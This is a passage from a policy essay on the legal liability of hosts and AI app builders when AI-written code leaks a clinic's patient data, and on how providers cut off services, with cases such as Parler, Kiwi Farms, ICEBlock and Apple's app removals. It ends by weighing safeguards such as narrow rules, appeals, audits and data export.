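Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a host isn't liable for illegal content that a customer stores if the host doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. Every host must give people a way to report such content. EU countries can't require hosts to monitor everything they store, and a host doesn't lose its protection by searching voluntarily and in good faith. This avoids the problem created by the American Prodigy decision, which discouraged hosts from moderating content by exposing those that did to greater liability.

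In the clinic's case, the protection would probably last until somebody sent the host a clear report, such as one giving the open table's address and contents. After that, the host would have to act. But a report to Lovable might not reach Supabase, so patients' data could stay exposed while the two companies worked out which should close the table.

This protection has limits. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an online marketplace couldn't use the older version of the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties. The marketplace was a controller, so the ruling's effect on a processor like Lovable is less certain.

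#### Product security and product liability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring safe defaults. Lawfare describes its main duties as secure design, risk assessments and at least five years of security updates. The act covers "products with digital elements", which include phone apps, installed programs, and remote services that a product's maker designed and that the product needs to work. It doesn't cover ordinary websites or software that people use only through a browser, although another EU law, NIS2, sets security duties for many cloud providers.

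The clinic's original tool therefore seems to fall outside the act. If the manager turned it into an Android app for patients, the app and its server code could fall within the act, even if they used the same badly protected table. The act would require makers of phone apps, but not makers of web pages, to ship their products with secure settings.

The new Product Liability Directive reaches further into hosted software. It treats software as a product however the maker supplies it, and an injured person has to prove only that a defect caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. Oxford Political Review's *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) concludes that companies must either pay for human review of AI-written code or keep such code out of products they sell in the EU. That conclusion is too strong for leaks, which the directive doesn't cover. It compensates individuals for death, injury,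 damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that they don't use professionally.

A patient whose treatment for incontinence became public might have a claim if the exposure caused a medically recognised psychological illness. Patients who were only embarrassed or inconvenienced would have to rely on the GDPR. If the agent wiped the appointment book, the clinic couldn't claim either, because the data was for professional use.

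It is also unclear whom the patient should sue. Under the directive, a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product made, which could cover the clinic. Lovable, whose agent wrote the code, might also be a manufacturer, and a liability limit in its contract wouldn't bind an injured patient. Courts haven't yet had a chance to settle this.

#### American law

Section 230, which Congress passed to override the Prodigy decision, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If the clinic were in Ohio, Lovable could argue that the patient records came from the clinic. The patients could reply that they were suing over Lovable's own code and settings. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snapchat's maker over a feature that displayed users' speed, because the claim concerned the product's design and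 not what users had posted.

An app builder whose agent wrote the faulty code is more exposed to this argument than a host that only runs the code. But even if Section 230 didn't protect Lovable, the patients would still have to show that it owed them a duty. Lawfare notes that the US has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) proposes holding software developers to standards like those for professional malpractice, but limiting claims to people with something close to a contract with the developer. The clinic might qualify under that proposal, but its patients probably wouldn't.

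*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) concludes that regulators and standards bodies still need to agree on who is liable for code that no person has examined. For now, a host's clearest duties begin when someone notifies it of a problem, and by then an outsider may already have obtained records from the software.

### Four decisions to cut off service

To act on a leak, a company needs the power to take an application offline or restrict it. Companies have also used this power in disputes unrelated to faulty software.

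In January 2021, after supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. Amazon said it had given Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence and that Parler couldn't remove such posts effectively. Parler got little more than a day's notice. It sued, arguing that its contract allowed 30 days to fix a breach, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned with another host after about five weeks offline.

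In September 2022, Cloudflare blocked the harassment forum Kiwi Farms because it believed that threats to people's lives were escalating faster than the police could respond. Three days earlier, its executives had publicly argued against making such decisions. They wrote that after Cloudflare dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 and the forum 8chan in 2019, authoritarian governments increasingly asked it to drop human rights organisations, often quoting Cloudflare's own reasons.

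In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of US immigration agents, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. Apple said law enforcement had told it about safety risks to officers. The developer, Joshua Aaron, compared the app to services that warn drivers about speed traps. In December he sued US officials, alleging that they had violated his freedom of speech.

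In the fourth case, the US imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court, though it was in contact with the court during the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts can be true, since one person can lose access while the court keeps its service, but they don't establish who decided to disconnect him. The court later planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

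These decisions hurt people with very different politics, and no engineer could have settled any of them with a test. Two engineers who disagree about immigration would get the same result if they tested whether the clinic's database shows appointments to someone who hasn't signed in, but they might never agree on whether ICEBlock endangers officers or protects families.

Phishing falls between the two, since the imitated bank can usually confirm whether a page is deceptive. The vaguer term "safety" can cover almost anything, as the removal of ICEBlock shows. Lovable's terms prohibit malicious code and "harmful, misleading" content, which gives the company a technical rule to enforce and very broad power to judge what customers publish.

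### Government demands and appeals

Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 because governments demanded it. Russia accounted for 1,213, followed by Vietnam with 335 and China with 196. Apple says that apps must follow local law and that it removes them only in the country making the demand. The total on Apple's web page looks like 20,459 because a footnote number runs into it, but the figures for individual countries add up to 2,045.

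Apple removed 1,213 apps in 2025 at the request of Russia's internet regulator, up from 171 in 2024 and 12 in 2023, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026). Apple doesn't name the apps, but the Russian investigative outlet iStories believes most were VPNs, which people use to reach blocked websites. When journalists asked about earlier removals, Apple said that refusing could mean it "would no longer be able to operate an App Store" in Russia, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). Apple also said the US government had encouraged it to keep working there.

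Counts of removed apps can overstate political censorship or miss it. China had 1,307 removals in 2024, but Heise's *Apple's App Store transparency report* says 1,131 of them were games without a required licence. Apple lists 39 removals for the US in 2025 and says all were apps from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, removed temporarily under a law about foreign-controlled apps. The list doesn't include ICEBlock, although the attorney general had publicly demanded its removal. A report that counts only formal demands can miss apps that a company removes under its own rules after a government request.

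Apple also received 26,305 appeals against removals of all kinds in 2025 and restored 423 apps, or about 1.6%. (Here too, a footnote marker makes the number look like 42,312.) Apple says most appeals fail because most of the apps involved had been removed for illegality or fraud. That is plausible, because a fraudster loses nothing by appealing, but the success rate could also be low because reviewers rarely change a colleague's decision. If 5% of the unsuccessful appeals were justified, Apple would have wrongly kept almost 1,300 apps out of the store.

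Developers seldom use the separate complaints system that EU law requires. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, which took an average of four days. That is quick for a legal complaint, but it is a long time for a clinic's patients to be unable to book appointments.

### Neutral infrastructure or wider duties

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has long argued that infrastructure companies should not judge content. A social network can remove one post, but a host or network provider often has to cut off a whole site, including material that nobody objected to. The people who lose access usually have no contract with the company and no way to appeal. Cutting off sites also shows governments which companies to pressure. In 2023 the EFF criticised an internet backbone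 company for blocking traffic to the forum Kiwi Farms, even though it condemned the forum's conduct. It wanted courts and police to deal with the people responsible.

This is a strong argument against asking Supabase to decide whether an app such as ICEBlock is acceptable. It applies much less to requiring Supabase to close tables by default, since that rule is the same for a conservative social network and a human rights group. App builders are also less like neutral infrastructure than backbone networks are, because they help write the software and know what the customer asked for.

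Supporters of wider duties point out that private companies already have to enforce some rules. Heim and colleagues cite airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding, and cloud providers, which are legally required to deal with child abuse material. They argue that providers of computing power for advanced AI should have legal obligations too. *Mapping AI Policy* adds that control over infrastructure becomes more valuable when the offender is anonymous or abroad. The person behind a fake bank page, for example, is usually harder to find than a German clinic manager.

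The same paper warns that controls applied further from the final user tend to be blunter, because the companies applying them know less about how people use the software. It generally favours strengthening defences over restricting capabilities, partly because restriction often requires concentrating power. By that standard, a platform's duty to protect patient records by default is easier to justify than its power to ban a customer.

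### Safeguards for customers

The first safeguard is a narrow, published rule, such as "Strangers must not be able to read patients' records", which gives the manager something specific to fix. By contrast, Lovable's terms allow it to withdraw a lovable.app address at any time for any reason, including "technical, operational, or business reasons". It generally promises seven days' notice, except in urgent cases. A customer cannot show that Lovable has used this power unreasonably, though it may well use it sensibly.

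A narrow rule also makes notice more useful. The DSA requires hosts to give customers reasons when they restrict content as illegal or against their terms. For the clinic, the notice should name the table, list what a stranger could read and suggest a repair. Lovable would have to pass on any notice from Supabase, since the manager has no Supabase account. The host should close the table at once, but allow time for a repair before imposing any wider restriction, such as closing the account.

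The DSA lets users of "online platforms" appeal through a free internal complaint process and to outside dispute bodies, whose decisions aren't binding. Online platforms are services that spread customers' material to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. The category generally excludes companies that only provide the underlying hosting, and small platforms don't have to offer these appeals. A clinic could therefore get reasons from its host but have no outside dispute body to appeal to.

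Independent appeals would be fairly cheap for technical rules, because the reviewer could repeat the host's test to see whether the table was open. If it was meant to be public, as with the bakery's price list, the owner could say so. Content disputes take longer and cost more, and even a perfect process won't make people agree about Parler. Both kinds of appeal need a quick decision. If a host can't decide within a day or two, it should normally restore an honest customer's service, unless that would expose people's data or put someone in danger.

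Audits are needed because many people never appeal. The clinic's manager might assume the company was right, or ask her agent to find another host. An outside auditor could examine a random sample of restrictions and publish, for each rule, how many were mistaken and how long customers waited for a correction. The auditor should also count informal government requests, so that a case like ICEBlock's would appear in the figures. Existing certificates don't replace these audits. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that common security standards, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, generally assume that people write and approve changes.

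Data export limits the damage when all of this fails. Under Lovable's terms, customers own their applications and data but lose the right to use the service when Lovable closes their account. A clinic still needs its appointment book after losing its account, so the host should provide a copy for a fixed period after closure. This right needs an exception for evidence of crime, so that the maker of a phishing page can't get a copy of the stolen card numbers.

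These safeguards protect customers mainly from the company's mistakes and bias, and much less from governments. No appeal within Microsoft could have lifted American sanctions on Khan, and Apple can publish every Russian demand it receives and still comply.

Choosing controls carefully can reduce this risk. A government can't easily use a closed default on database tables to silence anyone, because the default applies to every application alike. A scanner that checks every page for fraud is easier to misuse, because someone could set it to look for forbidden topics. A register of developers' legal names would let a hostile government find the people who made an app it disliked, even after the app was gone.
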